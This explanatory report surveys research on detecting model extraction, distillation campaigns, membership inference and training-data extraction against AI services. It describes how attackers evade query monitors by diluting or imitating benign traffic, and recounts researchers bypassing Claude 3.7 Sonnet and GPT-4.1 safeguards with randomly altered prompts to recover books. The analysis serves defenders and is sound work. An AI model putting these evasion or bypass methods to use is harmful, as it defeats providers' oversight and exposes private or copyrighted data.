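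To compute MMD, the detector first needs a similarity score for any two embeddings *x* and *y*:

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2*σ*²)

The score is 1 when the embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number *σ* sets how quickly it falls, and Liu and colleagues average the results for four values of *σ*. If *X* is a batch of benign queries and *Y* is the window, then:

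MMD²(*X*, *Y*) = *A*(*X*, *X*) + *A*(*Y*, *Y*) − 2*A*(*X*, *Y*)

*A*(*X*, *X*) is the average similarity between two different benign queries, *A*(*Y*, *Y*) is the same for two different queries in the window, and *A*(*X*, *Y*) is the average similarity between a benign query and one in the window. MMD² measures how much more similar queries are within each group than across groups. If the averages within the groups are 0.5 and 0.6, and the average across them is 0.4, MMD² is 0.5 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. If the window is another sample of benign traffic, all three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero.

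The detector sets its threshold without attack examples. It draws 1,000 pairs of batches from past benign traffic, computes MMD² for each pair, and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values. It then compares each new window with 20 benign batches and raises an alarm if the average MMD² is above the threshold.

The measured false positive rate was 0.3%, below the 5% that this procedure might seem to guarantee. Averaging over 20 batches explains most of the difference, because the average varies less by chance than the calibration scores, which each come from one pair of batches. When Liu and colleagues used one batch instead of 20, the false positive rate was 5.3%.

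### What the detector caught

Liu and colleagues paired attack queries with ordinary queries in fourteen ways. In one pairing, the attacker generated medical questions to copy a model's medical knowledge, while the ordinary queries were medical questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The table gives average results for their detector and three others, which they adapted to work on the same windows of text. The last five columns give the true positive rate for windows with different shares of attack queries.

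| Detector | False positive rate | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | 50% attack | 100% attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

MMD flagged about six of the 2,100 benign windows used to measure its false positive rate. At that rate, a service with a million queries a day would fill 667 windows and could expect about two false alarms a day. With the Mahalanobis detector, it could expect about 95.

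The Mahalanobis detector caught more attacks at the 5% share, but it also flagged about one in seven benign windows. By the formula given earlier, if 1% of windows contained an attack at the 10% share, about 76% of the MMD alarms would be right, compared with 6% of the Mahalanobis alarms. The table doesn't show which detector would catch more attacks if both had the same false positive rate.

PRADA and SEAT did much worse before Liu and colleagues adapted them. With their original rules, PRADA flagged 51.6% of benign users and 49.0% of attackers, and SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign users and 15.0% of attackers. Each detector flagged both groups about equally often, so its alarms gave almost no information about which users were attackers.

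One adaptation raised an alarm for unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. For SEAT, this increased the average true positive rate from 34% to 78%, but it also increased the false positive rate from 7% to 13%. SEAT's original rule flags traffic with too many similar queries, but some extraction traffic apparently contains fewer similar queries than ordinary traffic. An attacker who wants to learn as much as possible has a reason to avoid repetition.

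The averages for MMD combine very different results for different attacks. One attack put every question into a fixed template, and MMD detected all of its windows even at the 5% share. Two others used Wikipedia text against services whose ordinary traffic was general-knowledge questions. At the 5% share, MMD detected only 4% of those windows. At 10%, it detected 51% for one service and 61% for the other.

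### Why dilution weakens the signal so quickly

Detection drops sharply between the 10% and 5% shares because MMD² depends on the square of the attacker's share. If *D* is the MMD² between pure attack traffic and benign traffic, and attack queries make up a share *ρ* of the window, then on average:

MMD² = *ρ*²*D*

At a 10% share, the signal is therefore one hundredth of its full strength. At 5%, it is one four-hundredth.

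Longer windows help because they reduce the random variation that hides the signal. In a test on five of the fourteen pairings, Liu and colleagues found that the true positive rate at the 5% share rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500. The random variation in MMD² is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the window, so if an attacker halves their share of the traffic, the defender needs windows about four times as long. Detecting a 1% share as reliably as a 5% share in 1,500 queries would take about 37,500 queries.

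The provider can also lower the threshold. In the same test, lowering it from the value that 95% of benign pairs stay below to the value that 90% stay below raised detection at the 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, but also raised the false positive rate from zero to 1.6%. On a service with 667 windows a day, that would add about 11 false alarms a day.

The choice of embedding model also affected detection. Across five models and all fourteen pairings, the true positive rate at the 5% share ranged from 52% to 72%, while the false positive rate stayed between 0.3% and 1.7%.

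### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Liu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who chooses queries that look more like benign traffic, against a model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative. One version of the attack penalised sets of queries with a high MMD, and the other favoured queries close to the benign ones.

| Attack | Detected at 5% share | Detected at 10% or more | Accuracy of the copy |
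|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 100% | 76.4% |
| Penalty for high MMD | 70% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Queries close to benign traffic | 78% | 100% | 67.1% |

The attackers gained little by adapting, since the detector still caught most of their query windows, and their copies became substantially less accurate. Guessing would be right about half the time on this task, so the original copy was about 26 percentage points better than chance and the adapted copies were about 17 points better, a loss of about a third.

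This result is encouraging for defenders, but it comes from one attack on one simple task. Liu and colleagues say that a stronger attacker could choose from a larger pool of queries or rephrase them to look more ordinary. Someone distilling a general language model may also give up less by blending in, because ordinary customers already ask such a model to write code or solve problems, and a distiller wants the answers to those requests.

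### What happens if the benign traffic isn't clean

The detector learns what is normal from past traffic, which may contain undetected attacks. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding attack queries to the reference data and setting the threshold again. The table shows the share of windows that the detector then flagged.

| Attack queries in the reference data | Clean windows | 5% attack | 10% attack |
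|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When attack queries made up 5% of the reference data, the detector flagged most clean windows and almost none of those with a 5% attack. This is because the signal in the formula for diluted traffic becomes (*ρ* − *c*)²*D* when attack queries make up a share *c* of the reference data. The detector therefore responds to the difference between the window and the reference data, whichever contains more attack queries.

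The results fit this closely. The detector flagged about 1% of windows or fewer when the two shares were equal, 57% to 63% when they differed by five percentage points, and 90% to 94% when they differed by ten.

A provider could therefore accidentally train its detector to treat a long-running extraction campaign as normal. Clean traffic would then look unusual once the campaign stopped, and the resulting flood of alarms might be the first sign of it. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a trusted set of queries and controlling later additions. But if a provider could recognise every extraction query in its past traffic, it wouldn't need the detector.

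### What carries over to a real service

Liu and colleagues used public datasets in place of real customer queries in their tests. They drew each benign window at random from the same dataset as the reference data, so the two were similar by design. Real customers differ from one another, and a law firm that asks only about contracts may be as far from the average customer as an extraction campaign is. PRADA's errors on the traffic-sign camera and VarDetect's errors on unfamiliar clothing are small examples of the same problem. If a provider checked each account separately against its overall traffic, the false positive rate could be far above 0.3%.

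The detector also doesn't reveal what a customer intends. It detects a change in what people ask, which could mean that someone is copying the model or that a new customer is summarising Wikipedia articles. An alarm covers 1,500 queries and doesn't show which of them caused it. Investigators would need other evidence, such as the timing of the queries or links between the accounts.

One advantage of checking accounts separately is that honest traffic from other customers can't dilute the attack. Liu and colleagues found that windows containing only attack queries remained almost always detectable, even with only 100 queries. Short windows are useful because the accounts in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges each. The average account would never have filled a window of 1,500 queries, but would have filled six windows of 100.

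Pooling traffic from all customers largely avoids false alarms about unusual individuals, but makes the attack harder to detect. A thousand accounts that each send 100 queries a day produce 10% of the traffic on a service with a million daily queries, a share MMD would usually catch, but only 0.1% on a service with 100 million. Halving the share takes a window four times as long, so the provider would need a window of 3.75 million queries to detect a 0.1% share as reliably as a 5% share in a window of 1,500.

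A service of that size receives 3.75 million queries in about an hour. However, what people ask probably changes by more than 0.1% from one hour to the next, as offices close in one country and schools open in another, and the detector would respond to those changes too. Pooling only accounts linked by other evidence, such as a shared payment method, might work better because the attack would then make up a larger share of the window.

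Honest queries also change over months as customers find new uses for a model. Suppose that 5% of them moved to a new subject that differed from the old traffic as much as attack queries do. By the same formula, the detector would flag about 60% of windows with no attack under way. The provider would have to update its reference data to stop the false alarms, but each update could also add queries from a slow extraction campaign to that data. Liu and colleagues suggest recalibrating regularly and checking the detector against recent benign traffic set aside for testing. They tested their detector only on stored queries, so it remains unknown how often a live service would need to do this.

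## Can a careful attacker look like an ordinary user?

The simplest disguise is to mix extraction queries with harmless ones. The formula for diluted traffic, MMD² = *ρ*²*D*, follows from what MMD measures.

Suppose every query corresponds to a vector in a space with very many dimensions, chosen so that the similarity score of two queries is the dot product of their vectors. The average vector of a set of queries then summarises the whole set. Let *μ*<sub>b</sub> be the average for benign traffic and *μ*<sub>a</sub> the average for pure attack traffic. MMD² is the squared distance between them:

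*D* = ‖*μ*<sub>a</sub> − *μ*<sub>b</sub>‖²

Multiplying out the square gives the three average similarities that the detector computes. Liu and colleagues model a diluted window as a mixture, in which a share *ρ* of the queries comes from the attacker and the rest from honest customers. The average vector of the mixture is:

(1 − *ρ*)*μ*<sub>b</sub> + *ρμ*<sub>a</sub> = *μ*<sub>b</sub> + *ρ*(*μ*<sub>a</sub> − *μ*<sub>b</sub>)

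The window's average has moved only a fraction *ρ* of the way from benign traffic towards attack traffic. Squaring that distance gives *ρ*²*D*.

The same picture explains why longer windows help. The average of *n* randomly drawn vectors typically differs from the true average by a distance proportional to 1/√*n*. The signal has to stand out from this error, so the smallest share of attack queries that a detector can reliably find is also proportional to 1/√*n*. By this rule, a 10% attack in a window of 100 queries should be about as hard to find as a 2.6% attack in a window of 1,500. Liu and colleagues' detector caught only 4.8% of those 100-query windows in the test on five pairings.

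The number of attack queries that can stay hidden therefore grows with √*n*. If 75 can hide among 1,500 queries, about 150 can hide among 6,000 and 300 among 24,000, so the share that can hide falls from 5% to 1.25%. As long as benign traffic stays the same and the attack queries differ from it on average, mixing them with ordinary queries slows the attacker down, and no fixed rate of attack queries is safe forever. An attacker would do better to choose queries that don't differ from benign traffic at all.

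### What theory allows an attacker to hide

In *Covert Learning* (2021), Canetti and Karchmer asked whether someone can learn from an experiment that everyone else can watch. One of their examples is a drug company that pays an outside laboratory to run tests and doesn't want the laboratory to sell the findings to a rival. In their setup, a learner sends queries to an unknown function, and an observer sees every query and every answer. In model extraction, the learner is the attacker, the function is the provider's model, and the observer is the provider's monitor.

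Their definition of privacy relies on a simulator, an efficient program that receives only random inputs to the function and the corresponding answers. The simulator must use these to produce fake records that no efficient program can tell apart from the learner's real ones. If such a simulator exists, an efficient monitor can't distinguish the attacker from a customer who submits random inputs.

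Looking like an ordinary user helps an attacker only when chosen queries are more informative than random ones. For some functions, researchers know how to learn efficiently from chosen queries but know of no efficient way to learn from random examples. A covert learner can make a good copy of such a function while its queries look random, so it appears to be a user who couldn't have made one.

The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard. The problem is to find a secret string of *n* bits from examples. Each example pairs another random string with an answer to whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd or even. If all the answers are correct, anyone can find the secret by solving linear equations. If a small share of the answers is wrong, solving the equations spreads the errors, and no known efficient method recovers the secret.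 Canetti and Karchmer used this difficulty to disguise informative queries as random strings, and only the learner holds the key that makes the answers useful.

They proved that covert learning is possible for three kinds of target:

- noisy parity functions, which are the functions in the LPN problem itself;
- the strongest low-degree Fourier coefficients of a function, which are the simple odd-or-even patterns, each involving only a few inputs, that best match its outputs;
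- decision trees of polynomial size, meaning that the tree grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs.

The proofs for the second and third need a stronger version of the LPN assumption. The decision tree result is directly relevant to the monitor of Kesarwani and colleagues, which trains its own tree on a customer's queries to estimate what the customer has learned. A covert learner's queries would help that monitor no more than random examples would, so its estimate could be far too low.

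Karchmer then proved a more general theorem about defences that classify customers by the distribution of their queries. Such a defence is "complete" if honest customers can use the model freely, and "sound" if it catches attackers and stops them from copying the model. A defence with both properties could make a model provably safe, because attackers would have to use only queries that look honest, and for some models nobody knows how to learn enough from such queries to make a copy.

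Karchmer showed that an efficient defence that meets a basic form of completeness can't also be sound in general for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can represent, unless the stronger LPN assumption is false. The attack in the proof doesn't need to know which defence the provider uses or react to it.

These results don't show that anyone can copy a large language model cheaply and without being detected. The covert learner for decision trees sends bit strings that look uniformly random, and a customer who sent random characters to a chatbot would stand out at once. Karchmer extended the method to inputs whose features vary independently with unequal probabilities, but only for functions that depend on very few of those features, such as about 10 out of 1,000. The words in a sentence aren't independent, and a language model depends on far more than a handful of them. These methods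 are also "efficient" only in the technical sense that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which could still mean more queries than anyone would pay for.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee of detection, so a monitor may still catch attackers who use ordinary extraction methods. It also assumes the defender sees only queries and answers, not payment details or network addresses. According to a later paper, *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025), a learner who can query several separate sources doesn't need one of the theorem's conditions, an unproven assumption such as LPN.

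### How stateful detectors fared

Experiments on image classifiers have been discouraging for defenders. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested four detectors, including Blacklight and the 2019 detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner. Each detector compares new queries with stored ones. The attackers looked for small changes to an image or a malware file that would make the model misclassify it.

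Standard attacks never succeeded against the detector Blacklight, and an earlier kind of disguise worked in at most a third of cases. Feng and colleagues then adapted six attacks to evade four detectors, including Blacklight. Success rates against Blacklight rose to between 38% and 100%, depending on the attack and the images, and at least one attack succeeded almost every time against each detector. The extra queries cost $1 to $18 at the prices of online services. Blacklight's designers had estimated that an attacker who waited for its daily reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack.

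Blacklight and two of the other detectors refused suspicious queries. Each refusal gave the attacker some information about what the detector flagged, for only the price of the query. A monitor that quietly alerts an analyst reveals less. A provider can also make it more expensive for attackers to learn from refusals by suspending accounts after a few of them, as in the cost model of Debenedetti and colleagues.

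Changing the detectors' settings didn't solve the problem in Feng and colleagues' tests. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) explains part of the difficulty. It derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these detectors, given the trade-off with false positives.

These attackers needed only one successful image at a time. Blending in may be much harder for someone copying a model, who needs thousands of useful answers.

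### Honest users also move in groups

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested this for language models using real WildChat conversations. Each simulated campaign used 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 per account. No account was busier than an ordinary one. Khilar designed the monitor on earlier data, then tested it once, unchanged, on 17 later weeks.

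A monitor that looks for groups of accounts with unusually similar queries will always find some, because honest users coordinate too. Students share a homework deadline, and colleagues run the same script. An attacker's accounts are detectable only if they stand out more than the most distinctive honest group that week. Khilar calls this limit the "benign-coordination barrier".

Changes in subject from week to week also affect the MMD test. Khilar set it to raise a false alarm in 1% of weeks, but on the development data it did so in 11.6%. Liu and colleagues reported a much lower false alarm rate, but they used fixed datasets, where subjects don't change from week to week. In Khilar, the test caught campaigns of generated maths questions in 60% of weeks.

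If an honest group sometimes behaves exactly like the campaign, any monitor that flags one must flag the other. Suppose such a group appears in a share *π* of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share *α* of them. Then:

chance of detecting the campaign ≤ *α* / *π*

With *α* at 1% and *π* at 10%, the monitor can catch the campaign in at most 10% of weeks. A relay is a service that forwards its customers' requests to someone else's model and keeps the answers for training. Its queries come from real users, so they could match ordinary traffic almost perfectly. Khilar didn't simulate a relay. One that mixes several people's conversations in one account, or forwards only the most valuable requests, might still look unusual.

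When the match is imperfect, a patient monitor can add up evidence over time. If *G* measures how different a week with the campaign looks from a week without it (technically, the relative entropy), the best test needs on average about:

weeks to detection = ln(1/*α*) / *G*

For *α* = 1%, the numerator is 4.6, so detection takes about nine weeks when *G* is 0.5. For weak signals, halving the attack's share cuts *G* to about a quarter of its value. Detection then takes about 37 weeks, and the attacker may have finished by then.

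Khilar also calculated how much the hardest campaign to detect could gain. In this campaign, the attacker uses real users' prompts and merely chooses the useful ones more often than honest users would. If a share *p* of honest prompts is useful, then over *n* queries the attacker can add only about this many useful ones before the monitor can detect it:

extra useful queries = √(2*p*(1 − *p*)*n* ln(1/*α*))

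Only 1.48% of the honest prompts were about mathematics, the subject the attacker wanted. The 50 accounts would send 19,680 queries in 12 weeks, and about 291 of these would be useful to the attacker even if the accounts behaved like honest users. The attacker could hide about 51 more. This number grows with √*n*, which matches the result for MMD. The calculation assumes that the monitor knows which accounts to watch, and the attacker can hide more if it doesn't.

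### What imitation costs the copy

Khilar's most robust detector measures the direction in which each account differs from past traffic, but not the size of the difference. In the formula for diluted traffic, the difference is *ρ*(*μ*<sub>a</sub> − *μ*<sub>b</sub>). Adding harmless queries reduces *ρ*, which shortens this vector without changing its direction, so fifty padded accounts still differ from past traffic in the same direction.

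To measure how much an attacker gained from each campaign, Khilar trained a small language model on the collected answers and tested it on school maths problems. The model solved 3.5% of them before training. The table shows the improvement after 3,000 queries and the share of the 17 test weeks in which the detector caught the campaign.

| Campaign | Weeks caught | Improvement of the copy |
|---|---|---|
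| Generated maths questions | 100% | 10.4 points |
| Half generated maths, half ordinary prompts | 50–57% | 7.6 points |
| Real users' prompts, half of them maths | 4% | 2.2 points |

The detector had a false alarm rate of 1.9%, so it did little better than chance against the campaign in the last row, but that campaign had given up 79% of the improvement. The padded campaign gained about as much from 3,000 queries as an undisguised one gained from 1,000 (7.5 points), so the attacker paid for three times as many answers and still had about a 50% chance of being detected each week.

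The most effective campaign that escaped every detector in the development tests used maths questions that another model had rewritten in the style of real users. It improved the attacker's copy of the model by 4.4 points, 42% of the gain from an undisguised campaign. Only 7.9% of the rewrites passed as the work of real users, which left the attacker short of questions.

Other experiments also found that blending in makes an attack less effective. Liu and colleagues' attackers made less accurate copies when they adapted to avoid detection. In *Fraternal Twins* (2017), an attacker on a monitored decision tree sent 40 random cover queries for every real one and still couldn't extract the whole tree. That attacker didn't know what the training data looked like, which made it hard to design good cover queries.

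It is uncertain how far Khilar's measurements of the effect of stealth apply to a large company's campaign. The 4.4 points amount to about 18 problems out of 400, from one small model and two training runs per campaign. Stealth also didn't reduce the gains when the copying model already had the skill. A different small model improved by 9.8 points after only 100 maths prompts, apparently because it only needed to learn the expected answer format, and ordinary-looking prompts worked equally well. An AI company with a strong model of its own might copy some things this easily, but would probably find it harder to copy abilities its model lacks.

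Detection was also easier in most of the tests than it would be for a real provider, because hostile accounts made up 14% to 50% of the total. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 hostile accounts would be a share of 0.05%.

Detection also fell, from 98% to 32%, when a campaign grew slowly during the weeks that the monitor used to learn what was normal. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness when they put attack queries in the reference data. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of old reference data alongside the updated copies, so that the provider can compare them and spot a slow change.

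### Evidence from outside the prompts

The theorems and Khilar's main tests assume a defender who sees only the text of queries and answers. Liu and colleagues point out that real providers can also use timestamps, account details and rate limits. An attacker then has to imitate ordinary customers in what they ask, how they pay, when they work and where they connect from. For example, a relay may send ordinary prompts from accounts that all share a payment card.

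Even a few such links make query evidence much more useful. Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, as if investigators had already found them by other means. The monitor then used the prompts to find nearly all the rest, bringing the total to between 96% and 100%. These figures are optimistic because the monitor was also told how many accounts to look for, and Khilar set the thresholds with hindsight. Proxy networks exist partly to remove the links that investigators would use to find the first accounts.

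A provider can also test a suspicion by slowing down a group of accounts at random times and checking whether the work moves to other accounts. The random timing keeps an attacker from preparing by gradually changing what looks normal. In Khilar's simulations, this test caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but it took 12 weeks and slowed down any honest customers in the group. In 82% to 98% of runs, it also flagged an honest team that switched to backup accounts. To tell that team from a distiller, the provider would have to find out who the customers are and what they're doing with the answers.

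## Can attempts to learn about the training data be noticed?

Copying a model takes thousands of queries, which gives a monitor a pattern to look for. Learning about the training data can take far fewer. A membership inference test, which checks whether a particular example was in the training data, may need only one query, and that query can be an ordinary photograph or sentence.

### How a membership test works

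The attacker already has a record, such as a patient's scan, and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. The simplest test is to check the model's loss, a measure of its error, on that record. Training reduces the loss on the training examples, so a low loss suggests that the record was one of them.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows that a low loss is unreliable evidence that an example was in the training data. The paper tests this on a model that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. When half of the photographs came from the training data, guessing from the loss was right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the guesses should have been most reliable, they were right only 48% of the time, because some photographs are so easy to classify that the loss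 is low whether or not they were in the training data.

Carlini and colleagues therefore designed the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which compares the model's confidence with what the attacker would expect if the training data had not included the record:

1. The attacker trains many reference models on data similar to the target's, including the record in the training data of half of them.
2. For each reference model, the attacker notes the confidence *p* that it gives to the record's correct label, and converts this to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
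3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. The attacker submits the record to the target model and converts its confidence in the same way.
5. The attacker compares the heights of the two curves at that value:

likelihood ratio = height of the "with" curve / height of the "without" curve

If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

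Suppose the "with" curve is centred on 5 (a confidence of 99.3%) and the "without" curve on 2 (88.1%), each with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model's confidence is 99%, which is about 4.6 on this scale, the ratio is about 27, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easier photograph, the "without" curve might be centred on 4.5. The same confidence of 99% would then give a ratio of about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way.

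The rates here describe the attack: a true positive is a training record that it correctly identifies, and a false positive is any other record that it mistakes for one. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 5.6% of the training photographs with one query each. Adding a mirror image raised this to 7.5%, and using 18 versions of each photograph raised it to 8.4%. Using 162 versions brought no further gain.

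The attacker can trust a positive result even though these rates look low. If half of the photographs tested were in the training data, about 98% of the positive results from single queries would be right. Unusual records are easier to recognise than typical ones, as Carlini and colleagues found when they added deliberately mislabelled photographs to the training data. An average rate can therefore understate the risk to someone with an unusual medical history.

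An attacker does nearly all of the work where the provider can't see it. Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models that took about six minutes each to train, or about 26 hours in total. An attacker can also train the reference models before choosing a record to test. That version of the attack used only models trained without the record, and still identified 7.1% of the training photographs.

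### Why the test works poorly on large language models

LiRA is much less practical against a large language model, because training even one comparable reference model is usually too expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested how well it would work for an attacker who could afford the training. They trained more than 4,000 language models on web text, each with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards.

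Hayes and colleagues first trained models in a typical way, with a single pass through an amount of text suited to each model's size. Attacks that each used 128 reference models had AUCs from 54.7% to 69.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models were not consistently more exposed. The AUC was highest for a model with 85 million parameters and only 55.3% for the largest.

An attack with a low AUC can still badly expose a few records. In Carlini and colleagues' example, an attack that identifies 0.1% of the training records with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of only about 51%. By contrast, when Hayes and colleagues picked out the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, only 713 were actually in it.

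Repeated training on the same data made the models more vulnerable. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 57.3% after one pass through the training data to 79.7% after ten. Longer texts and texts that came late in training also tended to be easier to recognise.

Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 80% for less compute-intensive attacks on large language models. Hayes and colleagues explain that these studies used texts written after the model's training as their examples of non-training data. An attack could therefore score well by telling new text from old, without detecting whether a text was in the training data. In controlled comparisons, such attacks often do barely better than guessing.

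A membership test on a language model's training data is very hard to notice, but the result is usually of little use. Many chat services also return only text, without the probabilities that an attacker needs to compute the loss. The results could differ for much larger models or for private data that a developer repeats many times in training.

### Documents that a model looks up

Many companies connect a language model to a store of documents, such as medical records or internal manuals. When a user asks a question, the system finds the most relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A membership test on a RAG system checks whether a particular document is in the store. This is much easier than testing whether a document was in the training data, because the model has the document's text available when it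 answers.

*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a membership test that uses ordinary questions. The attacker has a language model write a one-sentence summary of the target document and 30 yes-or-no questions about its details. Each query combines one question with the summary, which helps the system find the document. For a paper about a sensor for ball-shaped robots, one question was whether such robots typically have a sealed outer shell.

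The attacker also gives the document to a second language model, which works out the correct answers. The score for the document is then:

score = (correct answers − *λ* × "I don't know" answers) / number of questions

An "I don't know" strongly suggests that the system doesn't have the document, so it lowers the score by a penalty set by *λ*. If *λ* is 1, a system that gives 26 correct answers to the 30 questions and one "I don't know" scores 0.83. One that gives 12 correct answers and ten "I don't know" answers scores 0.07. The attacker sets the threshold using similar documents that are known not to be in the store.

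Naseh and colleagues tested their attack on three collections of scientific and medical documents with four language models. Its AUC was between 92.7% and 99.5%. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified between 26% and 91% of the stored documents, depending on the collection and the model. Running the attacker's own language models cost less than two cents per document.

Most of the errors had simple causes. Sometimes the system answered questions well about a document it didn't have, because the store contained a similar one or the model already knew the answers. In other cases it found the right document but failed to answer the questions.

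### What detectors make of the questions

In earlier attacks on these systems, the attacker asked for the stored text more or less openly. Naseh and colleagues ran two detectors on all these attacks. The first was GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI. They gave it a few examples and told it to separate natural questions from attempts to probe the hidden text. The second was Lakera Guard, a commercial product that looks for attempts to override a model's instructions. The table gives the true positive rate for individual queries.

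| What the query does | GPT-4o | Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to repeat all the retrieved text | 92.8% | 13.4% |
| Tells the model to copy everything before the user's message | 100% | 58.4% |
| Uses role-play to request all the documents | 99.8% | 100% |
| Asks whether a quoted passage is in the retrieved text | 100% | 16.0% |
| Asks the model to fill in words missing from a document | 92.8% | 97.4% |
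| Asks a natural question about a document | 1.2% | 5.0% |

The rates in the last row are for single queries, but the attacker sends 30, so the new attack is easier to detect than they suggest. If each detector's decisions were independent, GPT-4o would flag at least one of the 30 questions about 30% of the time, and Lakera Guard about 79% of the time. In practice, the questions all share a summary, so a detector would be more likely to flag several of them or none.

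A single flag would still be weak evidence because, on the same assumption, a detector with a 1% false positive rate per question would flag about 26% of honest customers at least once if each asked 30 questions.

The example questions also all end with the same request to reply with "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". An operator who knew about the attack could search for that wording, but an attacker could easily change it.

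Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, cut the number of questions from 30 to five. Their attack replaces yes-or-no questions with open ones that draw out several details at once. A language model then checks whether the document supports each claim in the answer. The attack's AUC ranged from 75.7% to 99.1% across three collections and four models, compared with 62.7% to 93.0% for Naseh and colleagues' attack when limited to five questions. *E-MIA* (2026) also uses natural-looking questions, in four formats modelled on an exam.

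Nguyen and colleagues tested two detectors, and the one based on GPT-4 caught about 6% of the queries. At that rate, it would flag at least one of five questions about 27% of the time, close to the 30% for Naseh and colleagues' attack with GPT-4o. The shorter, five-question test may therefore be no harder to notice by its wording, though the two papers used different setups.

The other detector, Mirabel, flags queries that are unusually similar to a single stored document. It caught more of the attack, but its false positive rate reached 88.1%. This is unsurprising, since honest users are often looking for one particular document.

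### Why counting queries doesn't help

Liu and colleagues' detector caught attacks 59% of the time when they made up 5% of the queries. The MMD signal falls with the square of the attack's share. A test with 30 questions makes up 2% of a window of 1,500 queries, so its signal is about a sixth as strong as at 5%. A test with five questions makes up 0.33% of the window, so its signal is about 1/225 as strong as at 5%.

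Longer windows help detect a copying campaign, but they would make a membership test even harder to detect. The test ends after 30 queries, which would be only 0.5% of a 6,000-query window.

Questions about a medical paper don't stand out in a system built to answer questions about medical papers. The operator could check each account separately, but a student preparing a presentation might also ask 30 detailed questions about one paper.

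The number of questions helps with detection when someone tests many documents. Checking 1,000 documents takes 30,000 questions with the longer test and 5,000 with the shorter one. An operator might notice an account that asks about one document after another in blocks of the same size. Someone who only wants to know whether a particular person's file is in the store does not need to test many documents.

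### Getting a model to reproduce its training data

In training-data extraction, the attacker wants the text itself, so the text has to appear in the model's answers. The provider can look for it there even if nothing in the prompt is suspicious.

The best-known early example is *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made ChatGPT abandon its usual conversational style and produce training data at 150 times its normal rate. Their prompts told it to repeat a single word forever. A filter that searched prompts for requests for private or copyrighted text would have missed them, because they had nothing to do with the text that came out.

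Nasr and colleagues tested whether the text was memorised by comparing the answers with a large collection of web text that probably resembled the training data. They counted a match when at least 50 consecutive tokens (short pieces of text, about 38 words in total) were identical, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance. A provider can make the same comparison more easily because it has the actual training data.

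In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly as in the original, and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the original request. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to bypass the safeguards by sending randomly altered versions of the request until one worked.

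The table shows their most successful runs for the first *Harry Potter* book. The cost covers only the requests to continue.

| Model | Altered requests | Requests to continue | Cost | Share of book recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% |

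The runs used different settings, so they don't show which model leaks most. Most of the other attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published after the models' training and could not get past the first step with any model. All four models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Some of this activity would be visible in the prompts. Few honest customers send 258 garbled versions of the same sentence, let alone 5,179, and a near-duplicate detector could be suited to finding them. The attempts on Gemini and Grok left much less evidence. After the opening request, the log would contain a long series of requests to continue, as it might for a customer writing a novel.

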